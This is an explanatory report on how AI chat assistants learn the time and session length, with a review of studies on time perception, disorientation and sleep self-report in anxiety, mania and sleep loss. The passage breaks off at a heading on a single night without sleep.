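# How AI assistants should keep track of real time when a user's sense of time is impaired

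## What an assistant can know about the time and about a user's sleep

AI chat assistants write their replies using a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. People use these assistants at all hours, sometimes for most of a day. Some users are anxious, manic or short of sleep, and may misjudge how long they have been awake or what day it is. An assistant may then have both a clock time and the user's own account of the time, which may differ.

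In an invented case, a user first writes to an assistant at 10:40 on a Tuesday, about a funding application. They keep writing through the day, send nothing between 18:00 and 21:00, and then write through the night. At 05:40 on Wednesday, nineteen hours after their first message, they say they have been working "for an hour or two" and feel better than ever, and they ask for the best route to a 09:00 meeting two hours' drive away. The assistant congratulates them on a productive couple of hours and gives them the route.

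### Four quantities

Clock time is the date and time of day where the user is, in this case 05:40 on Wednesday. Session length is the time between the first and latest message of a stretch of use, leaving out long breaks. This session has lasted sixteen hours if its three-hour silence counts as a long break and nineteen if it doesn't, so whoever builds the record has to pick a cut-off. The message gap is the time between two successive messages. If the user's previous message came at 05:31, the latest gap is nine minutes, and an assistant that saw only this gap could think the user had just sat down to work.

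How long the user has been awake matters most for the drive, and the assistant cannot tell this from the conversation. If the user got up at 08:00 on Tuesday and has not slept since, they have been awake for 21 hours and 40 minutes. If they slept through the whole evening silence, they have been awake for 8 hours and 40 minutes. The user's estimate of an "hour or two" matches none of the four quantities, though it could be correct for something else, such as time spent on the latest draft of the application.

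### How the time reaches a model

A language model has no clock. It runs only from when a message arrives until its reply is complete, so it can't count the minutes before the next message. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls these periods the active and standby states, and explains why the amount of text is a poor substitute for a clock. Models handle text in tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and the time a text took is the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds per token. The seconds per token are fairly steady for the model's own output, so the length of a reply gives some idea of how long it took to generate. They vary widely for the user's input, because one person may think for ten minutes and type five words while another pastes in a long document in a second. In the example, nearly all of the nineteen hours passed on the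 user's side.

*TIME* (Das, 2026) points out that a model typically treats a reply after two seconds and a reply after two weeks as equivalent unless the text states the time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) calls this "temporal blindness". The model has to get the time from somewhere else, and there are five possible sources.

An assistant can get a rough sense of the current year from its training data, but not the hour. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) test for this sense of the year in two ways. They ask a model what year it is, and they also give it an opening such as "In 2019 there" and check whether the most likely next verb is in the past tense or in the present or future. The model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is no longer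 more likely. That year tends to be near the training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing, and people may keep using a model long after that.

The operator, meaning the company that runs the assistant, can put the date in the system prompt, the instructions and facts that precede the conversation. A date without an hour does not show whether it is night. If the software fills in the date only once, at the start of the conversation, the assistant in the example still has Tuesday's date on Wednesday morning. If the software updates the date and hour for every message, the model has the current time but no record of earlier times, so it cannot work out that the first message came at 10:40. Operators do not always publish what they supply, but Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points to a single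 date-and-time slot near the end of one of Anthropic's published prompts.

A model can learn much more from timestamps, the dates and times that the software attaches to messages and shows to the model. *Before You Continue* (2026), a test of whether assistants take elapsed time into account in everyday advice, puts a timestamp at the start of every message in most of its conversations and adds a line to the system prompt saying that these are the real sending times. The model can then calculate the session length and the gaps between messages, as long as the earlier messages remain in the text it receives. The software can also do the subtraction. In one variant of their experiment, Cheng and colleagues give the model the length of the gap instead of the two times. Das adds "ticks", turns that contain only a timestamp, so that the model can detect a silence before the user writes again.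 The timestamps must also use the right time zone. When a server in London stamps a January message 05:40, it is 14:40 for a user in Tokyo.

A clock tool is a small program that the model can call to get the time. With *Time MCP Server*, a Python package on PyPI, for example, the model sends the name of a time zone, such as Europe/Warsaw, and receives the date, the time and whether daylight saving is in force. The model gets this information only if it calls the tool, and a question about a driving route gives it no obvious reason to. By default the program takes its local time zone from the machine it runs on, which may be in a data centre far from the user. To work out how long a session has lasted, the model would also need a reading from the start of the session.

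That leaves the user, who can state the time or imply it. Some messages in *Before You Continue* give a phrase such as "Slept the night through, had breakfast" instead of a clock time, and the model has to infer roughly how long it has been. The user is also the only source on sleep, unless they have connected a sleep tracker. Reported sleep is what the user says about when and how much they last slept. The example contains none, since feeling better than ever describes mood.

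| Source | Clock time | Session length and message gaps | Hours since last sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The year, roughly | Nothing | Nothing |
| Date in the system prompt | The day; the hour only if the operator includes it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Timestamp on every message | Yes, given the right time zone | Yes, while earlier messages remain in the text | A limit on how much the user can have slept |
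| Clock tool | Yes, when the model calls it | Only with earlier readings to compare | Nothing |
| The user | What the user believes or says | What the user believes or says | Reported sleep |

A session record can put an upper limit on a user's sleep because it shows when somebody was awake and typing. If one person wrote all the messages in the example, and the evening silence was the only long one, that person cannot have slept much more than three hours since 10:40 on Tuesday. They may also not have slept at all.

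A longer gap between messages does not show that the user slept. In a sample conversation that Das prints, the user falls silent after studying late, and the model's reasoning at 8:35 the next morning includes the guess that "possibly they fell asleep" and the hope that they had a good rest. But during an eight-hour gap the user could also have worked a night shift, lain awake or talked to a different assistant. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with appointments. A user books a medical check-up for 6 May and comes back to the same conversation on 5 June. The assistant can tell from the clock that the date has passed, but not whether the user went, forgot or rebooked, so the correct state of the appointment is "passed-unresolved". Whether the user slept during a long gap is likewise unresolved until they say something about it.

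### Terms for the user's side

"An hour or two" is a duration judgement, an estimate of how long an interval lasted. It is retrospective because nobody had told the user beforehand that the interval's length would matter. A passage-of-time judgement describes how fast time seems to go. The two can diverge. For example, a person may feel that the night flew by and still know that it lasted nine hours.

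In *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016) collected both kinds of judgement from the same people by smartphone, eight times a day for five days. For duration, participants gave a numerical estimate of a tone's length and also pressed on the screen to produce a tone of a stated length. For the passage of time, they rated how time was passing compared with the clock, on a seven-point scale from "much slower" to "much faster". The tones lasted less than two seconds, so the findings about duration judgement may not hold for a sixteen-hour session.

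Temporal disorientation means not knowing, or being wrong about, the hour, day or date, or the order of recent events. The World Health Organization's classification of human functioning lists "awareness of day, date, month and year" separately from the subjective experience of duration and passing of time (*Time Orientation Technologies in Special Education*). Clinicians check orientation by asking for the date. An error of a day or two may be minor, but an error of months or years may signal confusion (*Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients*).

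Healthy people can lose track of time too. Perroy, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Three forms of temporal disorientation*, gathered written accounts from 149 people during the Covid-19 restrictions, and one of the themes they coded was trouble identifying the current day, week or month. Some researchers define temporal disorientation by how it feels. *Development and validation of a quantitative instrument*, which describes a questionnaire from the same period, calls it "a feeling of uneasiness". The user in the example would not count as disoriented under that definition, because they are at ease. They may not be disoriented in the clinical sense either, since they could know that it is 05:40 on Wednesday and still believe they started an hour or two ago. In that case, telling them when they started might correct the mistake, because they already know the time.

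Anxiety is worry or dread, with bodily signs such as a racing heart and tense muscles. Doctors treat it as a disorder when it persists and interferes with ordinary life. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and abnormally high or irritable mood. It usually lasts a week or more, and people often sleep very little during it without feeling tired. Hypomania is the milder form. Sleep deprivation means getting less sleep than the body needs, whether from missing a whole night or from several short nights.

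These states overlap, since an anxious person may lie awake for hours and a manic one may see no reason to go to bed. A clinician would be interested to hear a user say at 05:40 that they feel better than ever, because people who have simply missed a night's sleep usually want to sleep. But someone who napped in the evening and has just finished a difficult application could feel the same way, and an assistant can't tell from one message which explanation is right.

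### What an assistant might do with the time

If an assistant has access to the current time, its software or the model can track when the session began and how long the gaps in it were, without showing the user.

If the user in the example asks how long the session has lasted, the assistant can also answer correctly, even though the user has just estimated an hour or two. They started at 10:40 the previous morning and sent no messages for three hours in the evening.

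An assistant goes further when it volunteers the time, because the user did not raise the subject. It might mention that it is 05:40, or that the session began the previous morning. The standard form is a break reminder, which tells the user that they have been active for a long time and can come from either the interface or the model. Some of these remarks will be false alarms, reaching users whose situation does not call for them, such as a nurse on a night shift who slept all day.

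Or the assistant can change its advice. Before recommending a two-hour drive to this user, it could ask whether they have slept, or suggest taking the train or joining the meeting by phone.

Doing one of these does not guarantee another. *Before You Continue* scores them separately. It tests direct questions about elapsed time apart from ordinary requests, and for ordinary requests it distinguishes replies that mention the time but leave the advice unchanged from replies that change the advice. It also labels replies that ask the user for missing timing information. In the example, asking may be the most useful response, because only the user knows about the sleep. Su and colleagues likewise log whether a model calls the clock and separately judge whether its final answer still treats a past appointment as upcoming.

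Time anchoring means relying on a clock or dated record, rather than the user's word, to tell the time and how long something has lasted. User framing is what the user says or implies about time, such as "it's only been an hour" or "I don't need sleep". The question is which of the four behaviours should hold regardless of user framing. Correctly answering a direct question about the time is the easiest to justify, provided the record is sound, though a wrong time zone or a shared account can make it unreliable. Mentioning the hour to an adult who says they feel fine, or withholding a route they asked for, is harder to justify from a clock alone, because the justification depends on how long they have gone without sleep, which a clock doesn't show.

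## Experiments and surveys on the sense of time in anxiety, mania and sleep loss

At 05:40, the user in the example said they had been working "for an hour or two", although they had sent their first message nineteen hours earlier. Even excluding the three-hour evening silence, they had underestimated the time by a factor of at least eight. Psychologists have two kinds of evidence on whether anxiety, mania or a missed night of sleep could cause such an error. In laboratories, they ask people in these states to judge intervals, usually of a few seconds. In surveys and long sleep-deprivation studies, they record whether people lose track of the hour, the day or the order of events. The laboratory measurements are more exact, but very few cover an interval as long as even a short chat with an assistant.

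### The internal-clock model

Many researchers explain errors in duration judgement with the internal-clock model. Späti, Aritake and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling circadian and sleep-homeostatic effects on short-term interval timing*, describe how it works:

1. A pacemaker emits pulses, at a rate that depends on the state of the body.
2. The pulses pass through a switch, which attention controls. When attention wanders, some of them fail to get through.
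3. An accumulator in working memory counts the pulses that arrive.
4. A comparator checks the count against a reference memory, which links numbers of pulses to durations the person has learned before.

The model leaves open which brain cells do this, and it has rivals, but it makes predictions that an experiment can check.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person's pacemaker normally emits ten pulses a second, so they have learned to treat 100 pulses as ten seconds. Then something speeds it up to twelve pulses a second, but their reference memory stays the same. In an estimation task, they see a light for ten seconds and say how long it lasted. The accumulator reaches 120 pulses, so they answer twelve seconds. In a production task, they press a key when they think ten seconds have passed. They reach 100 pulses after 8.3 seconds, so they press too early.

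If a person's internal pacemaker usually runs at rate r and currently runs at rate s, the person estimates an interval of T seconds as T × s/r and produces it as T × r/s. A faster pacemaker therefore lengthens estimates and shortens produced intervals. In both cases, more time seems to have passed than really has.

Distraction has the opposite effect. If only eight of every ten pulses get through the switch, the person estimates ten seconds as eight and takes 12.5 seconds to produce ten. An experimenter can't tell from a short estimate alone whether the pacemaker slowed or the switch lost pulses.

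### Anxiety

Researchers can make healthy people anxious by warning them that an electric shock may come at any moment. In the main study of *Anxiety makes time pass quicker*, Sarigiannidis, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) did this with 29 healthy volunteers in a brain scanner. The volunteers first learned a "short" interval of 1.4 seconds and a "long" one of 2.6 seconds. They then saw pictures of faces and pressed a button to show whether each had lasted closer to the short or the long interval. A coloured border showed whether they were safe or at risk of a shock to the wrist.

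Before the main task, the researchers found the duration that each volunteer called short and long equally often. They showed 78% of the pictures for that duration, so a change in the answers could not come from a change in the pictures' timing. Under threat, the volunteers pressed "short" more often. The effect was modest (d = 0.44), meaning that the average shift was 0.44 times the standard deviation of the individual shifts. It cannot be converted into seconds because the volunteers only chose between two buttons.

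The same group had earlier found a larger effect in *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* (Sarigiannidis, Grillon and colleagues, 2020), which reported three experiments on anxiety with 20 to 25 people each. The first used intervals of 0.3 to 0.7 seconds and the other two 1.4 to 2.6 seconds. In the third, the researchers threatened shocks but never gave any, so pain cannot explain the result. People judged intervals as shorter under threat in all three experiments, with a pooled d of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.94).

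Two further experiments tested fear, which the researchers define as a response to certain, immediate danger. Volunteers could tell from the colour of each picture whether a shock was certain to follow. Earlier researchers had found that fear makes intervals seem longer, but Sarigiannidis and colleagues could not reproduce this.

The researchers had predicted the effect of anxiety from the attention switch. A person waiting for an uncertain shock attends partly to the shock and partly to the picture, so they miss some pulses. Later results complicate this explanation, though the bias itself is better established. Volunteers given a demanding mental task without any threat did not judge time as shorter, so distraction alone may not be enough to cause the bias. In the 2026 scans, some of the brain areas that responded to threat were also more active when volunteers judged a picture as long,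 which fits the idea that anxiety and timing compete for the same resources. But volunteers with a stronger bias did not show a stronger brain response to threat, and the researchers note that they had too few people to detect a link of ordinary size.

In everyday experience, however, anxiety often seems to slow time down, and an anxious wait for a test result or a reply can seem endless. People also say that time slows down in car accidents and other unpleasant events, as the 2020 paper acknowledges. Diamant and Kalfon Hakhmigari (2025), in *Temporal disorientation during war*, cite research that links negative emotions to a feeling of time slowing down, and list waiting and threat among the conditions that distort the sense of time.

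These findings may be compatible with the shock experiments, for two reasons. First, somebody waiting for a reply keeps checking the time, while a volunteer under threat is thinking about the shock. Summarising earlier work in *Experiencing a slow passage of time*, Fernandez Velasco, Perroy and colleagues (2022) write that arousal tends to speed up the felt passage of time, while boredom and attention to time slow it down. Second, "the wait dragged on" is a passage-of-time judgement, whereas choosing "short" or "long" is a duration judgement. Despite its title, the 2026 study measured duration. Experiments with intervals of under three seconds cannot show which explanation is right for a wait of an hour.

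An anxious user might therefore overestimate or underestimate how much time has passed, depending on whether they are watching the clock or worrying about something else. All the volunteers in the 2026 study were healthy, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the laboratory effect extends to people with an anxiety disorder.

### Mania

Most experiments on mania involve people with bipolar disorder, who have episodes of mania or hypomania and usually also of depression. *Time perception in bipolar disorder* (Escelsior, Amadeo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 such studies, with 455 patients and 545 healthy controls. Only 121 of the patients were manic or hypomanic when they took part. For intervals of less than a second, patients mostly performed like the controls, though few of these patients were manic at the time. For longer intervals, manic patients tended to overestimate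 their length and depressed patients to underestimate it, while patients in remission resembled the controls.

The clearest evidence in the review comes from Bschor and colleagues, who in 2004 tested 30 manic patients, 32 depressed patients and 31 controls. All three groups gave similar estimates for intervals of 8 and 43 seconds. At 109 seconds, manic patients gave longer estimates and depressed patients shorter ones. When asked to produce intervals of 7, 35 and 90 seconds, manic patients ended them too soon. In 1984, Tysk found similar results in 11 manic or hypomanic patients, who counted seconds too fast and overestimated intervals of up to about half a minute. Under the internal-clock model, a fast pacemaker would make people both overestimate intervals and end the ones they produce too early.

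A third study is harder to interpret. Mahlberg and colleagues asked 28 manic patients to reproduce an interval they had just experienced by pressing a key. The patients were accurate at six seconds but stopped early at 37 seconds. Escelsior and colleagues count this as overestimation, following a convention that treats any early stop as a sign that time seemed long. Martin, Gergel and Owen (2018), in *Manic temporality*, cite the same result as evidence that manic patients remember intervals as shorter than they were. The clock model doesn't favor either reading, because the same pacemaker times both the original interval and the copy, so if it ran fast throughout, the two errors would cancel out. Impatience could also make someone stop early.

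Only two of the 11 studies used intervals of more than five minutes, and their results conflict. Bschor and colleagues showed participants a film lasting 12 minutes and 40 seconds. Both patient groups overestimated its length. The manic patients overestimated it the most, at about 28 minutes. Tysk asked about an interval of seven to eight minutes and found no difference between patients and controls. Together, the two studies included 41 manic or hypomanic patients.

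#### Long estimates and fast time

The manic patients who overestimated the film's length also reported that time was passing much faster than usual that day. This seems contradictory, because people usually say that time flew when they have underestimated how much of it has passed. But the patients were making two different kinds of judgement. Estimating the film's length is a duration judgement, which the clock model predicts will be longer when the pacemaker runs fast, while describing the speed of the day is a passage-of-time judgement. Racing thoughts and constant activity could make the day feel fast and also fill each minute with more events, so that a short film seems long. Escelsior and colleagues similarly suggest that an accelerated flow of subjective time explains the long estimates, though this is an interpretation of the pattern and not a separate finding.

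A manic user's remark that the night flew by is therefore not an estimate of how long it lasted. If the result for the film held for longer periods, which nobody has shown, a six-hour session would seem to a manic user to have lasted about thirteen hours. The user in the example underestimated the time instead, so even if they are manic, a fast internal clock does not explain their "hour or two".

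The review also gives little basis for predicting who will misjudge time. Most of its studies that compared patients' performance with symptom severity found no link, though Ryu and colleagues did find a link in 22 manic patients who judged how long emotional pictures were shown. The studies that checked for an effect of medication found none.

#### Knowing the past and planning ahead

Misjudging minutes is different from not knowing the day. Martin and colleagues interviewed 12 people with acute mania for about an hour each, partly to test the psychiatrist Eugène Minkowski's 1933 idea that a manic person "lives only in the now". The interviews did not support it. All 12 could describe earlier manic episodes, many of them in detail, and talk about concrete plans, such as paying for a television licence that week. Yet all of them, while in hospital with a diagnosis of mania, denied being manic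 at the time, and almost all denied that they would have another episode.

The researchers did not ask participants for the date, as a clinician would, and they chose people who could describe their experience well, so the interviews cannot show how often manic patients are disoriented. But they show that someone can be severely manic and still place events correctly in the past and the coming week. An assistant and such a user could therefore agree on the date but disagree about whether anything was wrong.

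### A night without sleep

In *Sleep Deprivation Influences Diurnal Variation of Human Time Perception* (2010), Soshi, Kuriyama and colleagues tested 18 healthy young men on a ten-second production task. Each man did the task at about 21:00 and again at about 09:00, both on a night when he slept and on a night when he stayed awake. The laboratory had no clocks or other signs of the time.

| | Around 21:00 | Around 09:00 the next day |
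|---|---|---|
| Night with sleep | 11.16 seconds | 11.60 seconds |
| Night awake | 11.14 seconds | 10.94 seconds |

People normally produce longer intervals in the morning than in the evening. The men did so after a night's sleep but not after a night awake, when their morning intervals were significantly shorter than after sleep. On the clock model, this means that the pacemaker was running faster and time seemed longer. The shorter intervals do not mean that the tired men were worse at the task, since the 10.94 seconds they produced was closer to the ten-second target than the 11.60 seconds they produced after sleep.

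Späti and colleagues followed 18 young men through two periods of almost 39 hours awake. Every two hours, the men estimated and produced intervals of 10 and 40 seconds. Their estimates started too short and rose towards the correct value, while their produced intervals started too long and ended too short. An internal pacemaker that speeds up with time awake would cause both changes. Apart from individual differences, the researchers modelled the ratio of the response to the true interval as the sum of a 24-hour body-clock rhythm and a change that depends on hours awake. The second part follows exp(−t/18.2), where t is hours awake, so about 63% of its total change takes place in the first 18.2 hours. Estimates of 40 seconds rose less than estimates of 10 seconds, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of paying steady attention to a longer interval.

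Other laboratories have not always found this, and Späti and colleagues list several conflicting results. Esposito and colleagues tested 54 people over a night without sleep and found no effect. Miró and colleagues kept people awake for 60 hours and found that the intervals participants produced grew longer, which would imply a slower pacemaker. Some of these studies told participants to count, while Späti and colleagues told them not to, and counting may hide changes in the internal clock. Soshi and Späti also shared several co-authors and worked at the same institute in Tokyo, and both groups tested only young men. The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain, and its size is small.

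#### Six per cent

The difference between 11.60 and 10.94 seconds is about 6%. Nobody has shown that a distortion measured over ten seconds applies to hours. If it did, the error would be about 20 minutes in a six-hour session and just over an hour in the example's nineteen hours. It would also be in the wrong direction for that user, because a faster pacemaker makes time seem longer. Somebody who had worked for six hours would think that about six hours and 20 minutes had passed.

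Such a distortion cannot by itself explain how someone loses track of a night. Of the three states, only anxiety has consistently made time seem shorter in the laboratory, and researchers have measured this only for intervals of less than three seconds. For sleep loss, the result of Miró and colleagues also suggests that time seems shorter, but those of Soshi and Späti suggest the opposite. A more likely explanation is that the user judged the time retrospectively. Participants in production and estimation tasks know they have to judge time and can attend to it, whereas a person absorbed in a funding application has to work out afterwards how long it took, from memory and from clues such as daylight or meals. The experiments did not test this kind of judgement, except possibly the one with the film.

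### Losing track of hours and days

Much of what psychologists know about disorientation after long sleep loss comes from older studies, since researchers now consider it unethical to keep volunteers awake for more than 48 hours. Waters, Chiu and colleagues (2018), in *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis*, reviewed 21 studies of 760 healthy people who had gone without sleep for between 24 hours and 11 days. They describe the following sequence:

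| Time awake | Typical symptoms |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 hours | Anxiety and irritability may begin; few changes in perception |
| 24 to 48 hours | Visual distortions, simple hallucinations, feelings of detachment, temporal disorientation |
| 48 to 90 hours | Complex hallucinations and disordered thinking |
| After 72 hours | Delusions |
| About five days | A state resembling acute psychosis |

The evidence for changes in perception is much stronger than the evidence for disorientation. Twenty of the 21 studies recorded distortions or hallucinations, but only four recorded any distortion in the sense of time. Participants in these studies said that time seemed to pass slowly or had become a "hodgepodge". Waters and colleagues cite only two studies as evidence of gross temporal disorientation, one with 26 military personnel who stayed awake for up to 98 hours and the other with seven medical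 students who stayed awake for 72 hours.

The claim that disorientation begins after 24 to 48 hours has even weaker support. Waters and colleagues cite the same five studies for it as for the onset of detachment and dissociation. Only one of the five, a study of 20 people in a public talking marathon, is also cited for a distorted sense of time, and the five include neither of the two studies of gross disorientation. The review suggests that some people become disoriented after several days awake, but it does not establish how many do so after one night.

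Even if the timing is right, the user in the example had been awake for at most 21 hours and 40 minutes, just short of the 24 hours at which the range starts. An assistant should not assume that a healthy person who has missed one night of sleep no longer knows what day it is. It has more reason to consider that possibility after two or three nights, when hallucinations and confused thinking would be at least as serious a concern.

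The review has other limits. Almost nine in ten participants were men. Researchers supervised participants closely and kept them occupied, unlike someone alone with a laptop. Waters and colleagues also excluded studies of psychiatric patients, so the sequence drawn from healthy volunteers may not apply to mania, in which sleep loss and abnormal mood occur together.

### Surveys during lockdown and war

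People can lose track of the day without missing any sleep, as many found during the Covid-19 pandemic. Fernandez Velasco and colleagues analysed questionnaires completed by 3,306 people in France, most of them students, in May and June 2021, near the end of a long curfew. About half said time had sometimes passed more slowly since the pandemic began, about a quarter said it had passed faster, and another 7% reported both.

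People who reported slow time also reported more confusion about the day or month and about the order of events than people who reported fast time. The gap for the order of events was large, at 0.90 standard deviations. People who reported only fast time found it easier than before to remember the order of events. It would therefore be a mistake to treat "time is flying" as a sign of confusion, at least in the general population.

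Perroy and colleagues, whose 149 written accounts date from a few months earlier, suggest that people lost track of the day because restrictions removed many of the working weeks, outings and family gatherings that normally separate one day from another. One person described realising that it was Sunday only when they wanted to go shopping. None of the 149 mentioned trouble judging durations. However, the questionnaire included being unsure of the day as an example, but not misjudging how long something took, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that people had no trouble with durations.

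Perroy and colleagues call people disoriented only if they notice that they are lost in time and care about it. Some respondents did not know what day it was and did not mind, because they had nowhere to be. Others knew the date but could not believe it. Telling this second group the date again would not have helped, but it would have been useful to the person who wanted to go shopping. A user who works alone through the night, without meals or appointments, also has few events to mark the time.

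Diamant and Kalfon Hakhmigari gave a Hebrew version of the French questionnaire to 374 employed people in November 2023, about a month after the start of the war in Israel. None were in military service or had left their homes because of the war. Participants who reported more confusion about the date and the order of events also reported more depression, anxiety and stress, with a correlation of 0.35. (The study gives this figure as negative, apparently because a low score on the confusion scale means more confusion.) They also reported more burnout and more conflict between work and family. Unlike in France, confusion had almost no relation to whether time felt fast or slow (a correlation of 0.05). The link between slow time and confusion may depend on the kind of crisis or on who answers the survey.

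None of these surveys can show that distress causes disorientation. Confusion about the date might be distressing, or a third factor, such as loss of routine, isolation or poor sleep, might cause both. Fernandez Velasco and colleagues claim only an association, and they suspect that feeling that time passed quickly and being well oriented had a common cause, possibly how much social contact people had. Respondents also rated their own confusion and distress on the same form, so someone in low spirits may have answered both gloomily. No one checked whether the people who felt confused about the day could name it correctly.

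### What is well shown for each state

The best-supported result for each state concerns short intervals, and for sleep loss even that is in dispute.

| State | Judging short intervals | How fast time seems to go | Knowing the hour, day or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Well shown in healthy volunteers: intervals under three seconds seem shorter | Mixed: deadlines rush, waits drag | Confusion goes with general distress in surveys; cause unknown |
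| Mania | Fairly well shown: intervals from several seconds to about two minutes seem longer | Faster, in a study of 30 manic patients | Not tested; 12 patients gave orderly accounts of past and future |
| Sleep loss | Small effect, probably towards longer; studies conflict | Slower, in a few old reports | Reported after three to four days awake; poorly documented for one night |

None of the experiments measured how well an anxious, manic or sleepless person can tell whether they have been doing something for two hours or ten, which is the evidence an assistant would most need. Apart from the film, they hardly tested intervals longer than a few minutes, and the sleep-deprivation studies that report severe disorientation kept people awake for days. An assistant therefore has no tested way to correct a user's estimate, and it could not predict from a diagnosis whether that estimate will be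 too long or too short.

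## How well people report their own sleep and tiredness

Before recommending the drive, the assistant in the example could ask whether the user has slept. A user who answers "I slept fine" may be wrong about how many hours they slept. They may have the hours right but not notice how much the lack of sleep has slowed them down. Or they may know they slept only three hours and see no problem with that, as often happens in mania. Researchers have measured the first two mistakes, but almost always in people who were not manic at the time.

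### Hours slept

Researchers check a person's account of a night's sleep against polysomnography or actigraphy. Polysomnography, the standard method, uses electrodes to record brain waves, eye movements and muscle tension. Actigraphy uses a motion sensor on the wrist and counts long periods of stillness as sleep. It is cheap enough to use for weeks, but it can record someone as asleep when they are lying still but awake.

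People with insomnia often overestimate how long they took to fall asleep and underestimate how long they slept. Hermans, Nano and colleagues (2020), in *Sleep onset (mis)perception in relation to sleep fragmentation*, recorded 31 people with insomnia at home for one night. On average, participants took 18 minutes to fall asleep but reported 31 the next morning. Individual estimates ranged from 53 minutes too short to 145 minutes too long.

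The researchers suspected that these errors were related to a person's sense of time. About a week before the recording, participants had covered the clocks in the room, sat back and pressed a key when they thought ten minutes had passed. On average they pressed it after 548 seconds, about 9% too early.

People often don't notice that they have slept if they wake again soon, so the researchers had to allow for broken sleep before comparing the two errors. They assumed that people remember falling asleep at the start of their first unbroken stretch of more than 30 minutes. Someone who dozes from 23:20 to 23:35 and then sleeps soundly from 23:50 should therefore report 23:50. The researchers then calculated how far each report was from this prediction. People who had pressed the key earlier tended to overestimate the time they took to fall asleep by more (a correlation of −0.50 in 29 people).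 A fast internal clock would explain both errors, because it would make ten minutes in a chair and half an hour in bed seem longer than they were.

This study was small, and three earlier ones found no significant difference in time estimation between people with insomnia and healthy controls. But those studies did not account for how far each person misjudged their sleep. Hermans and colleagues also found that people who were more worried or physically tense at bedtime really did take longer to fall asleep. After the same allowance for broken sleep, these people's reports were no less accurate than other people's. An anxious user who complains of lying awake may therefore be largely right.

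The largest of the comparisons in bipolar disorder is *Misperception of sleep in bipolar disorder* (Ihler, Meyrel and colleagues, 2020). In that study, 133 patients, all between mood episodes, and 63 healthy people wore a wrist sensor for 21 days and then estimated their average sleep over that period. Both groups reported about 40 minutes less sleep than the sensor had measured. *Sleep disturbances in the context of neurohormonal dysregulation*, which used sleep diaries, instead reports overestimates of sleep.

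| Study and group | Reported sleep | Sleep measured at the wrist | Error in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ihler and colleagues, bipolar disorder | 7 h 26 min | 8 h 07 min | 41 min too short |
| Ihler and colleagues, healthy | 7 h 07 min | 7 h 46 min | 39 min too short |
| *Sleep disturbances in the context of neurohormonal dysregulation*, bipolar disorder | 7 h 58 min | 7 h 08 min | 50 min too long |
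| *Sleep disturbances in the context of neurohormonal dysregulation*, healthy | 7 h 18 min | 6 h 43 min | 35 min too long |

Diaries do not seem to explain the difference. Ritter, Sauer and colleagues (2016) also used daily diaries in *Comparison of Subjective and Objective Sleep Estimations in Patients with Bipolar Disorder*, and their 21 patients underestimated their sleep more than 28 healthy people did. The sensors may differ in how they score quiet wakefulness. Whatever the reason, an assistant can't correct a user's report by adding or subtracting a fixed number of minutes.

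Low mood seems to make people's reports of their sleep less accurate. Ihler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between reported and measured sleep in patients who were well. They cite a study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that found no correlation in 24 patients who had mood symptoms at the time. *Toward a Digital Future in Bipolar Disorder Assessment*, a review of actigraphy studies, describes two studies that link more severe depressive symptoms to a larger gap between reported and measured sleep.

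Ihler and colleagues also found larger errors in people who reported less sleep. This is partly because underestimating sleep produces both a low report and a large error. Still, it is a reason not to treat "I got two hours" as exact.

These studies suggest that an ordinary report of sleep is typically wrong by about an hour, which matters little if an assistant only needs to know whether a user slept last night. But none of them measured the error in people who were manic, and they mostly compared averages over several nights, so they can't show how often someone who has not slept at all claims a full night.

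### Noticing one's own impairment

Van Dongen and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this in 2003. They randomly assigned 35 healthy adults to spend four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 nights, and kept another 13 awake for three nights in a row. Every two hours during the day, participants took a ten-minute reaction test, and the researchers counted lapses, or responses that took over half a second.

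Lapses became more frequent throughout the two weeks in the four-hour and six-hour groups. By the end, the six-hour group performed about as badly as people who had missed one whole night of sleep, and the four-hour group as badly as people who had missed two. Both groups' ratings of their own sleepiness rose at the start and then almost levelled off. After 14 short nights, ratings on one scale had risen by about one point, compared with more than two points after three nights without any sleep. The two groups also felt about equally sleepy, although the four-hour group performed worse.

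The researchers found that lapses grew roughly in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18 hours a day, which exceeds that limit by 2.16 hours daily, or about 30 hours over two weeks. Someone who misses a night's sleep and stays awake for 40 hours exceeds it by about 24 hours. This helps show how two weeks of six-hour nights can do as much harm as one night without sleep. The limit is an average, and individual limits varied widely.

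Van Dongen and colleagues concluded from participants' sleepiness ratings that they were largely unaware of their growing impairment. But a person can feel only slightly sleepy and still notice that they keep missing the signal. The groups were also small, with 9 to 13 people each, and only six of the 48 participants were women.

Other laboratories have confirmed that short nights impair performance, but they have not always found that people stop noticing. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed for a week, and lapses increased steadily in the three-hour group. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* compares sleepiness ratings from several such experiments. In most, sleepiness jumped after the first short night and rose modestly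 afterwards, but Lo and colleagues found that it kept rising strongly from the second night. In an earlier week-long experiment by David Dinges's group, sleepiness and lapses changed in broadly similar ways, and people tended to feel worse about a day before they performed worse.

#### After a single night

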